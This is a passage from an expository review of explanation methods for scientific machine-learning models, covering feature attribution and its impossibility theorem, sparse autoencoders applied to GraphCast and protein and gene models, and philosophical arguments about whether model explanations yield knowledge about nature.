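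The interventional values describe the model, which never uses x₂, while the observational values describe the data, in which x₂ is just as informative as x₁. Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version, because a feature that cannot affect the output should get no credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the opposing argument, by Aas, Jullum and Løland, that interventional values require running the model on inputs that never occur. In the example, one such input has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and a neural network's output for an impossible input like this may mean very little.

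Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on the purpose. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model used, which calls for interventional values. A biologist may care more about the data. Chen and colleagues used measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by observational values found more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values, even though the observational values gave credit to genes that the model ignored.

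Correlated features can prevent any ranking from being faithful, stable and complete at once. In the example above, a model that returns x₂ would make exactly the same predictions as one that returns x₁, and retraining could produce either. A faithful ranking would put x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so it could change on retraining and would not be stable. A ranking that is the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it ties the two features, which makes it incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can have all three properties in such situations.

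### Gradients and counterfactuals

Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly. For feature j, it is the slope ∂f/∂xⱼ. Researchers often display the slopes for an image as a heat map. Hakim and Agrawal used such slopes to find which changes to the weather would turn Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Sandy.

A slope shows only how a model's output responds to small changes in an input. Suppose the output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 3 the slope is zero, which could suggest that x doesn't matter, although reducing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, another method, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies by the distance between them. From a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 afterwards, so the attribution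 to x is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The attribution depends on the baseline, and from a baseline of 2 it would be 0.

A counterfactual explanation is a second input, as similar as possible to the first, for which the model gives a different output. DeGrave and colleagues made counterfactuals by hand when they swapped the side markers on chest X-rays. A computer can also search for the smallest change that has the desired effect, but it may find an input that could not exist. A counterfactual also does not show what would change the real outcome. Chen and colleagues lowered loan applicants' predicted risk of default by setting their most important features to average values, but the same changes would not necessarily make a real applicant more likely to repay.

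### The impossibility theorem

Scientists often use attributions to infer what would happen if a feature changed. For example, Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study eligibility rules for cancer trials, and took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences are unreliable in general.

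The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the model's average output over a baseline set of inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

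Suppose a scientist wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature changes by up to δ, and decides from the attribution alone. For any decision rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the chance that a rule accepts "rises" when "rises" is true, and sensitivity is the chance that it rejects "rises" when "falls" is true. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

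An attribution that satisfies completeness does not show whether raising a feature would raise or lower the model's output. Suppose two models each use one feature, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the data, and the case of interest has a feature value of 0.5. Model A returns the feature itself. Its output is 0.5 and its average output is 0, so completeness requires an attribution of 0.5. Model B returns 1 minus the feature when the feature is near 0.5, and elsewhere its values are set so that its average output is also 0. Its output for this case is 0.5, so the attribution is again 0.5. But raising the feature slightly from 0.5 raises A's output and lowers B's.

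The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the case of interest, and the baseline must include values more than δ away. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to combine the local behaviour with different behaviour elsewhere, as B does. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not. The theorem does not cover observational Shapley values, because they can break the linearity condition by crediting a feature that the model ignores. When the features are independent, however, observational Shapley values equal the interventional ones, so they are no safer.

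The theorem concerns the worst case, so it leaves open whether attributions work for the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could reveal which way the output would move and whether the output was sensitive to a feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients and two related methods sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image tests are less informative because they concerned single pixels, whereas a scientist would usually ask about a whole region.

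Some questions still have reliable answers. The gradient is accurate for a small enough change, and for a larger one, a scientist can simply change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output changes by ε somewhere within a distance δ, and the model's slope never exceeds L. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n runs at random points can detect this with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

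If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a possible watermark, a chance above 90% takes about 20,000 runs.

### Simple substitutes

Another approach is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. In symbolic regression, a computer searches for a formula that fits the data or a black box's predictions. A related method called SINDy, which MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, describe, starts from a list of candidate functions f₁, f₂ and so on. It assumes that a system changes at a rate

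dx/dt = α₁f₁(x) + α₂f₂(x) + …,

where most of the coefficients α are zero. Given the candidates x, x², x³ and sin x, for example, it might describe a growing population by 0.5x − 0.005x². A biologist could see from this formula that growth stops when x reaches 100.

In the orbit study by Vafa and colleagues, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the comparison model but produced only wrong formulas from the network trained on orbits. Symbolic regression cannot find a law that depends on a quantity missing from the data.

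Short decision trees and linear models with few features are interpretable by design. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy such models lose. Murdoch and colleagues recommend them when the underlying relationship is simple enough, or when accuracy matters little. The loss of accuracy may be small, because many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and a simple one may be among them. This is plausible for a table of a few well-chosen measurements, but much less so for a global weather map or a protein sequence, where someone would first have to work out which measurements to use.

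Protein language models learn from large collections of protein sequences, usually by predicting missing amino acids. *PLM-eXplain* makes such a model partly interpretable by dividing its internal representation into properties that biologists have defined and a remainder that is still a black box. Classifiers built on both parts had high accuracy, but this doesn't show that the interpretable part is accurate enough by itself.

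### Probes and interventions

The third approach is to study a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. A probe is a small model that predicts a known quantity from these activations. If a linear probe can predict a planet's distance from its star, for example, the network's activations contain that distance in a simple form.

But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Older work on protein language models had a similar weakness. It examined attention weights, which set how much one position in a sequence influences another. According to the review *From conservation scores to language models*, up to 63% of the strong attention weights linked amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. The review warns that this correlation does not prove that the models rely on structure to make their predictions.

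An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers change some activations, let the network finish its calculation, and see whether the output changes as expected. They need to know which activations to change, but a single activation often responds to several unrelated things.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are patterns of activations, so they are different from the input features in an attribution. For a list of activations v, the autoencoder calculates

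α = TopK(W₁(v − b)),
v̂ = W₂α + b.

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and α lists how active each feature is. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the autoencoder's reconstruction v̂ as close as possible to v. Researchers don't specify the features in advance, so they have to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

MacMillan and Ouellette applied this method to GraphCast, which represents the atmosphere internally as a mesh of 40,962 points with 512 activations each. Their autoencoder had 4,096 features, with 32 active at each point. They matched features to known weather using maps on which volunteers had marked tropical cyclones. The best feature identified cyclone points with an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single activation scored 0.01. F1 combines the share of flagged points that are correct with the share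 of cyclone points found, and a perfect score is 1.

Two other features rose and fell with the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic, although GraphCast receives no data on sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that GraphCast infers the ice from other variables, but acknowledge having shown only a correlation. Sea ice follows the seasons, so a feature that tracked winter cold could show much the same pattern.

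They tested the cyclone feature by changing it during forecasts of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. At every six-hour step, they multiplied the feature's activation by 1 + γ and left everything else alone. Positive values of γ made the storm stronger and negative values made it weaker, while its path stayed roughly the same. For moderate changes, the winds and pressures also kept the balance expected around a cyclone:

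g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv.

Here Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the eye, v is the speed of the wind circling it, g is gravity and f represents the Earth's rotation. At γ = 0.5, the storm grew out of control. The cyclone feature clearly affects the forecast, but the balance is weaker evidence that the feature itself represents the physics of a cyclone, because later layers of the network may have corrected an unrealistic state.

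### What a feature's label leaves out

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, found that a feature with no physical meaning can strongly affect a model's forecasts. One of GraphCast's features is active at the same mesh points whatever the weather. Removing it raised the error in two-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa surface by 19%, while removing a feature that tracks rotating air near the ground (vorticity) hardly changed the global error. Checking only the features with a meteorological label would have missed a part of the network that the forecasts depend on.

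Gu and Last also tried to correct GraphCast's tendency to underestimate the strength of cyclones. In forecasts of seven rapidly strengthening storms, they amplified a vorticity feature and a feature linked to convection (the rise of warm, moist air). Amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51% when they chose the best setting for each storm with hindsight. The table shows the median errors when they chose each storm's setting using the other six storms.

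| Forecast | Median pressure error |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | 6.4 hPa |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 hPa |
| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 hPa |
| Ordinary statistical correction | 2.3 hPa |

Correcting the forecasts with the convection feature made them worse, and correcting them with the vorticity feature worked about as well as adding the average error from the other storms. All seven storms strengthened rapidly, so these results don't show how either correction would affect the forecast for a storm that didn't.

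The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on the random start of its training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, each from a different random start. The best cyclone feature's median F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five. Its lead over the second-best feature was large in one autoencoder and very small in another.

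Every autoencoder had several features that tracked the position of cyclones, and some of these features also tracked the shape of the low-pressure area. In GraphCast's deeper layers, the leading feature matched a cyclone's position six hours later more closely than its current position. This makes sense because GraphCast turns the present weather into a forecast six hours ahead.

### Proteins and genes

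Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find many familiar patterns in protein models. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that InterPLM, published in 2025, found thousands of features in the protein language model ESM-2 that match binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains. GPT-5 agents labelled all 16,384 features for a newer model, ESMC, and assigned 2,984 to ligand-binding sites and 1,189 to catalysis.

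Labels written by a language model need checking. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent description can be false. For example, a label might attribute a feature to a motif at one end of a protein when the feature is also active at the other end. The paper proposes deriving a falsifiable prediction from each label.

Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, matched features to experimental data. They trained an autoencoder on ESM2 with an added penalty that encourages nearby amino acids to activate the same features. They then compared its 40,960 features with 270 known motifs, short sequence patterns with a particular function. For the typical motif, the best feature had an 88% chance of being more active on an amino acid inside the motif than on one outside it, compared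 with 80% for an ordinary autoencoder. With so many features, some will match a small motif by chance, so they left out motifs with fewer than 20 known amino acids.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether selecting features could improve predictions. They used experiments on how mutations affect protein stability to select 1,404 features, and ignored the rest. On proteins unlike those used for the selection, the median correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for the unmodified ESM2 across the whole dataset. Part of this gain probably comes from the experimental data, which ESM2 had not been trained on. They also used the selected features to design more stable proteins, but evaluated the designs only by computer.

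*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features in the model that matched amino acids already known to keep nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, stable at high temperatures. The features also pointed to other amino acids that may be stabilising, but confirming this would require making the proteins and measuring their stability.

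Models of DNA also contain recognisable features. The review *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes features in the genome model Evo 2 that correlate with exons, the parts of a gene that cells keep when they process its RNA copy, and introns, the parts they cut out. Guan, He and Zhang (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, found that even a small model has features for the binding sites of transcription factors, which are proteins that control gene activity.

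Recognising a transcription factor's binding site is different from identifying the genes it controls. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, tested whether Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells, had learned which genes each factor controls. The features that sparse autoencoders extracted from the models corresponded to biological pathways and protein interactions. Kendiukhov compared these features with the results of CRISPRi, a technique that turns down a chosen gene. Only 3 of 48 transcription factors produced feature responses specific to the genes they regulate. Adding data from several tissues raised this number to 5.

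In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), removing features and tracing the effects through later layers correctly predicted the direction of change in CRISPRi experiments 56.4% of the time, little better than chance. The models seem to have learned which genes tend to be active together, but not much about which genes control which.

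Researchers have also begun to apply autoencoders to co-folding models. *PairSAE* (2026) applies them to the internal table of relations between pairs of components. Scientists can also test whether a model has learned physics without looking inside it. *An Evaluation of Biomolecular Energetics Learned by AlphaFold* examined more than 3.4 million interactions in 3,939 structures. It found that AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3 have captured basic energetic principles but predict the wrong partner for nearly a third of side-chain interactions.

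### A possible discovery in blood

In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire studied how a model called Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Its finding about the length of the fragments may be new, because earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, a chemical change to DNA, but not to fragment length.

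Probes could recover both methylation and fragment length from the activations, but they could not show which of the two the model relied on for the diagnosis. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate which features mattered most for the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

Goodfire next built a simple model from fragment lengths. Goodfire used data from 81 people to choose 11 of 2,478 candidate measurements, then tested the model on 25 people from another study. The table gives the chance that a model scores a random patient above a random healthy person.

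| Measurements used | Chance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 78% | 56–95% |
| Methylation | 55% | 29–79% |
| Mix of cell types | 54% | 31–78% |
| All three | 84% | 66–97% |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but the intervals overlap so much that a sample of 25 people is too small to show that it works better than methylation. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may be correlated with something else that differed between patients and healthy people. Validation in larger groups was under way. Establishing a biological mechanism would require laboratory experiments, which Goodfire has not done.

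### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation can look convincing because it matches what a scientist expects. One test is to replace the model's learned weights with random ones and apply the explanation method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it does not depend on what the model learned. MacMillan and Ouellette ran this test on GraphCast. The autoencoder features from both the trained and the random network had daily and seasonal cycles, so these cycles are not evidence that GraphCast has learned anything about the weather. But the random network's features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's features looked much more like weather patterns. The researchers compared the 20 most active features of each network by eye.

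Researchers can also test an explanation method by planting a shortcut. For example, they can add a small mark to every positive training image, train a model, and confirm that its accuracy falls when they remove the mark. They then know something that the model uses, and a good method should find it. Passing this test doesn't show that the method can find subtler cues. The leukaemia simulation by Chen and colleagues was slightly different, because the researchers knew which genes determined the simulated drug response but didn't know in advance which genes the model would use.

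Scientists can also compare several methods. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University recommend that biologists do this, trying a range of settings for each method, and warn them against picking out the results they like (Williams and Auperlee, 2024, *CMU Researchers Outline Promises, Challenges of Understanding AI for Biological Discovery*). Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The two kinds of Shapley value, for example, can differ because they measure different things. Agreement between methods does not prove that they are right, because they can share a flaw.

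Interventions need a control, since any change to a network's activations may disturb its output. Gu and Last reduced the convection and vorticity features to their normal level for calm weather, then did the same to unrelated features that were active about as often. Across the seven storms, reducing the convection feature removed a median of 2.5 hPa of the predicted strengthening and reducing the vorticity feature removed a median of 3.0 hPa, while reducing the unrelated features removed less than 0.1 hPa. This is good evidence that GraphCast uses both features to forecast cyclones, but weaker evidence that they represent convection and vorticity, because Gu and Last chose those labels from the weather in which the features tend to be active.

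## From an explanation of the model to a claim about nature

A meteorologist who knew exactly how GraphCast forecasts cyclones would still have to ask whether real cyclones work that way. Scientists often skip this question. They train an accurate model, apply a method such as Shapley values, and assume that the features with the highest values are the ones that matter in nature. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this assumption needs evidence that neither the model nor the explanation can supply.

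### The argument

Their argument has four premises.

1. A test of reliability compares the model's predictions with what happened.
2. A test of faithfulness compares the explanation with the model.
3. A claim about the structure of a phenomenon concerns the causes or mechanism behind the outcomes. To draw such a claim from a model, a scientist has to know that the model works as the phenomenon works.
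4. Neither test takes the phenomenon's structure as an input. Reliability depends only on its outcomes, and faithfulness only on the model.

So a model and an explanation that pass both tests do not establish a claim about nature's structure. Higher scores, even perfect ones, don't help because neither test compares the model's structure with nature's. More detailed explanations don't help either. An account of every calculation inside a network gives more information than a list of Shapley values, but the additional information is about the network.

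Among the orbit networks of Liu and colleagues, for example, the one that made better long-range predictions mainly represented the ellipse, not the force. A scientist who explained only that network would have found Kepler's description of an orbit but could have missed the gravitational force that Newton identified as its cause.

### Three cases

Oh and Jin support the argument with three cases, each with a model that agrees with reality over a wider range than the last. They begin with the COVID-19 detectors that relied partly on the side markers in X-rays. Heat maps correctly highlighted the markers, but they highlighted cloudy patches of lung in the same way. Researchers could tell that the markers were the shortcut because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for. The detectors' poor results at other hospitals confirmed this.

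A shortcut can be impossible to detect with the available data. Suppose that in every hospital researchers can reach, staff position sick patients differently from healthy ones for an X-ray. One network uses signs of disease, while another uses only the patient's position.

| Patient | Network that uses disease | Network that uses position |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, in the usual position for sick patients | Sick | Sick |
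| Healthy, in the usual position for healthy patients | Healthy | Healthy |
| Sick, in the usual position for healthy patients | Sick | Healthy |

Only a patient like the one in the last row could reveal which network is which, and by assumption no such patient appears. Adding patients from another hospital doesn't help. If position and disease no longer go together there, the shortcut fails and the researchers are back in the first case. If they still go together, the two networks agree on every new patient as well.

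To tell whether a network relies on signs of disease or on the patient's position, researchers would need images in which the two aren't correlated. They could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the position, or look for a ward where staff position everyone the same way. The first method requires knowing what the disease looks like, and the second requires knowing where the correlation breaks down. The networks can't provide either kind of knowledge.

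A correlation this perfect must be rare, but an imperfect one can be almost as hard to notice. If 1% of sick patients were in the healthy position, a test set with 5,000 sick patients would contain about 50 of them. A network that uses position would miss those 50 and still identify 99% of the sick. To notice the problem, someone would have to think of scoring the 50 separately. A faithful explanation would help by showing that the network uses position, which any doctor would recognise as a flaw. Doctors can't yet make that judgement about a feature whose role in the disease is unknown, such as the length of DNA fragments in Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's.

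In the last case, the model uses no shortcut and is right about every possible input, but it still need not work as nature does. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) illustrates this with two programs that calculate factorials. To calculate 7!, one program multiplies upwards from 1 to 7. The other starts from 7! = 7 × 6!, replaces 6! with 6 × 5!, and continues down to 1 before it multiplies anything. Both programs give the same answer for every number, so we can't tell from the answers which program produced them.

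Two models could likewise predict a phenomenon perfectly, one by steps that match nature's and the other by different steps. Each would have a faithful explanation. A scientist who happened to train the matching model would form a true belief about nature, but if she had trained the other, she would have had equally good test results and a false belief. Oh and Jin conclude that her true belief is a matter of luck and does not count as knowledge.

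### Replies to the argument

One reply is to build the phenomenon's known structure into the model, so that a faithful explanation has to describe it. Oh and Jin accept that this works, but point out that the structure then comes from the modeller's assumptions. It is also only as detailed as the modeller made it. NeuralGCM, for example, combines equations of motion with a learned correction. Meteorologists would learn nothing new from an explanation of the equations, and explaining the correction would raise the original problem again.

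Another reply is that scientists seldom need a guarantee. A model's success could make it more probable that the model has learned the mechanism, without proving it. Suppose a scientist thinks this is as likely as not, and plans a test under new conditions that a model with the mechanism would pass 90% of the time and a model without it 30% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has learned the mechanism rises from 50% to

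(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

This is a good reason to keep testing models under new conditions, and it limits what the argument shows. But the calculation depends on the 30% figure, an estimate of how easily a model could succeed in some other way. It has to come from knowledge of the phenomenon, and it can be badly wrong. Meteorologists might have thought that a model could make good ten-day forecasts only if small errors grew rapidly in it, as they do in physics-based models, until AI models made good forecasts without that growth. In Oh and Jin's last case, models with and without the mechanism pass every test, so the probability stays at 50%.

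### How it could happen and how it does happen

Oh and Jin rule out only one use of explanations. Philosophers distinguish a how-actually explanation, which identifies what really produces a phenomenon, from a how-possibly explanation, which identifies something that could. Explaining a model can suggest a how-possibly explanation, but even that needs outside support, such as a fit with existing theory or a way to test it. Without such support, researchers can't tell whether they have a promising hypothesis or a quirk of the training data.

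Sullivan illustrates the distinction with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a board to represent people of two races. A coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. With eight neighbours, for example, a coin stays if at least three are of its own kind. After enough moves, the board becomes segregated. The model shows that segregation could arise from individual preferences alone, without any discrimination by institutions. It doesn't show that real neighbourhoods became segregated in this way. Researchers tested that about twenty years later and found limited evidence that such preferences are one of the causes.

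### Sullivan's case against blaming opacity

Until those studies appeared, Schelling's model had what Sullivan calls high link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it represents. People could see how the model worked, but it did not yet explain real segregation. Sullivan argues that missing evidence also limits what scientists can understand from neural networks, far more than the networks' opacity does.

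The main support for this comes from comparing three networks that are about equally opaque. One detects melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so link uncertainty is low, and the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Its developers trained it mainly on white skin, which limits the explanation to patients with white skin.

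Deep Patient, the second network, learned from the records of about 700,000 hospital patients to predict 78 diseases, including schizophrenia. It raised predictive accuracy by 15%, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, even though that should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, knowing that a patient was tested does little to help predict who is ill. If so, the network's predictions partly depended on doctors' decisions to order tests. Deep Patient shows that records can be used to predict disease, and it points to correlations worth studying, but it doesn't explain why anyone falls ill.

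The third network predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it distinguished a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time, and a lesbian from a straight woman 83% of the time. The researchers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones, and Sullivan cites other evidence against the theory. The network therefore doesn't explain anything about the origins of sexual orientation, even though its predictions are accurate.

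The comparison is persuasive evidence that opacity can't be the whole problem, but less convincing evidence that opacity hardly matters, because researchers may have to look inside a network to establish the link. The evidence about moles supports the melanoma network only if the network uses the mole's appearance and not something else in the photograph. Sullivan recognises this and excludes models about which scientists know only the inputs and outputs. For other models, Sullivan relies on heat maps and similar tests to rule out shortcuts. Bilodeau and colleagues later found such methods close to guessing on images, which makes that reliance harder to defend.

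### Trusting a track record

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows why the process is reliable. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing how the brain processes images. Durán (2023) applies the idea to machine learning in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*. On this view, a city can be justified in opening cooling centres based on a WeatherNext 2 forecast of record heat, because the model's forecasts matched the records of 2022 well.

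Oh and Jin agree with Durán that a model's track record can support its predictions. They disagree only about whether the same record can support a claim about mechanism. The record of WeatherNext 2 gives the city a reason to expect heat, but it is not evidence of what causes the heat. Even for predictions, the record covers only the conditions in which someone has checked the model.

Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* points out that chess players rely on engines whose moves they often can't fully understand, because the engines are unquestionably stronger than people. It asks whether scientists will give AI systems the same authority. That authority is easier to justify in chess, because engines play whole games and the results are beyond dispute, whereas a claim about the cause of a disease may take years to check.

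Predictions can also be valuable without any claim about mechanism. According to the NetGalley description of Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*, AI predictions that scientists don't fully understand have already helped them design possible new drugs and helped paralysed people speak again.

### A defence of explanations after training

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists can gain justified insights from explanations of black boxes. One reason is that people accept similar explanations from human experts. Studies have found that experts often attend to different things from those they later report, so their explanations are partly reconstructions. People still trust these experts because their judgements are usually right.

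The comparison with doctors gives less reason to trust explanations of a model than it seems to. A doctor's record of correct diagnoses is a reason to believe her next diagnosis, but a much weaker reason to believe her account of how she reached it if that account is partly a reconstruction. By analogy, a model's accuracy supports its predictions, but explanations of it need separate evidence.

Oh's other reasons provide for that support. An explanation suggests a hypothesis, researchers test the hypothesis on the phenomenon, and the result helps them choose better explanation methods. Oh calls what this cycle produces "mediated understanding". The explanation doesn't have to be completely accurate, as long as researchers state its limits and have tested it within them. Physicists use simplified models in much the same way. The defence doesn't cover explanation methods that do no better than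 chance.

With these conditions, the two papers are compatible. The 2024 defence relies on experiments to turn a hint from the model into knowledge, and the 2026 paper argues that the hint is not knowledge without experiments or similar corroboration. They differ in emphasis, and the later paper leaves open what would count as good corroboration.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2023) centres on the same division of labour. Duede argues that a model's opacity is a serious problem when its output is itself the evidence for a claim, but matters much less when the output only suggests where to look and scientists then justify the claim by ordinary means. In one of Duede's examples, a network led mathematicians to an unexpected link between two kinds of property of knots. They went on to prove a theorem about the link, and the proof justifies the theorem without anyone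 having to trust the network.

The temperature error that Christensen and colleagues found over Ethiopia fits this description too. GraphCast's forecasts drew attention to the region, but the evidence that ERA5 was wrong is the station reports from the wrong hour. The researchers did not need to know how GraphCast had avoided the error.

Even with Duede's distinction, opacity still causes one problem. Testing a hypothesis takes time and money, and a black box that produces hundreds of candidates may give scientists little help in deciding which to test first.

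### Evidence from outside the model

Oh and Jin list several kinds of outside evidence that could help, including established theory, interventions on the phenomenon and agreement with other systems whose structure scientists already know. Each kind has supported or undermined claims about the models in earlier sections.

Theory is the easiest check to apply. When MacMillan and Ouellette amplified GraphCast's cyclone feature, they could compare the altered storm with the known balance between wind and pressure. Liu and colleagues could recognise the force inside their network because Newton had already written down the formula. But theory is most helpful where scientists already know the answer. If a network learned a law nobody had thought of, there would be no formula to compare it with, and a disagreement with existing theory could mean either a mistake or a discovery.

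Interventions can test a new claim about nature if researchers intervene on nature as well as on the model. When Gu and Last reduced GraphCast's convection feature, the forecast storms strengthened less, which is evidence about GraphCast. Equivalent evidence about storms would require reducing convection in a real one, which nobody can do. Biologists, however, can turn down a gene in living cells. Kendiukhov compared the features inside two models with the results of such experiments and found that few of the features matched the genes that each transcription factor controls. Without the experiments, researchers might have mistaken the features' neat correspondence to biological pathways for knowledge of how genes control each other.

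When scientists can't run an experiment, they can check whether independent systems agree. A meteorologist could reduce convection in a physics-based model and see whether the storm responds as it does in GraphCast. The physics-based model also has errors, but they are unlikely to be the same as GraphCast's, because the physical equations don't come from ERA5, the data GraphCast was trained on.

Agreement between similar models is much weaker evidence. If three models each had a 20% chance of making a particular error, and the errors were independent, all three would make it less than 1% of the time. If they all learned the error from the same training data, they could all make it 20% of the time. All four co-folding models that Škrinjar and colleagues tested built part of one ligand in the same wrong mirror-image form, so four matching answers from such models may be little better evidence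 than one.

### Solutions that nobody understands

All of this assumes that scientists can follow the explanation. Mario Krenn, who works on AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will soon solve problems in ways that physicists can no longer follow. Huckins (2026), in MIT Technology Review's *AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?*, reports that Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because he sees the goal of physics as understanding everything from first principles.

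Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* (AI designs experiments that no human understands any more) describes an AI-generated design for a gravitational-wave detector that improves on earlier ones, although nobody understands why it works. Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried to teach people what a network has learned. Kim and colleagues worked with AlphaZero, a chess system that learned by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns inside the network. This agreement is useful because AlphaZero learned independently, with no human games to copy.

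In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, with Kim as senior author, looked for concepts that people did not already have. Their 2023 preprint describes the method.

1. Represent a concept as a list of numbers, v, that corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations. Among the lists that fit the concept, choose the one with the smallest total |v₁| + |v₂| + …, which tends to set most of the numbers to zero and keeps the concept simple.
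2. Keep the concept only if it contains information found in the activations from AlphaZero's games but not in those from human games.
3. Keep it only if another AI system that lacks the concept can learn it and use it to choose moves.
4. Find chess positions that illustrate the concept, and turn them into puzzles.

The concepts came from both AlphaZero's network and its search through possible continuations, so they could include plans that take several moves. In one puzzle, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where the kings usually shelter. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side.

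Four of the world's best grandmasters attempted puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's moves without any explanation in words. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards, and their comments suggested that they understood some of the plans. Schut and colleagues think the new concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess.

The experiment with four players shows that people can learn something from AlphaZero that they probably did not know. It doesn't show how much the players understood, since a player can learn to recognise positions where a surprising move works without knowing why it works. Huckins also notes that it is hard to judge how complete their understanding was. The researchers had discarded any concept that another AI system could not learn, so the experiment provides little evidence about the hardest concepts, which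 are the ones Krenn warned about.

Doing the same in science may be harder, since science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle. Scientists also have to give their colleagues reasons, while a grandmaster can win with a move she can't explain. Huckins reports that Kim sees no guarantee of success but considers the work urgent, partly because she wants her children to be able to become experts in something and enjoy understanding it deeply.

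### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, understanding can be studied separately from truth, because a proof can settle whether a claim is true. AI systems can now write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a proof that passes is correct.

Oh and Jin's problem does not arise here, because the evidence for the theorem is its proof, and the proof's correctness doesn't depend on how the AI system found it. A proof is also stronger evidence than any track record, because it covers every case, including those nobody has tested.

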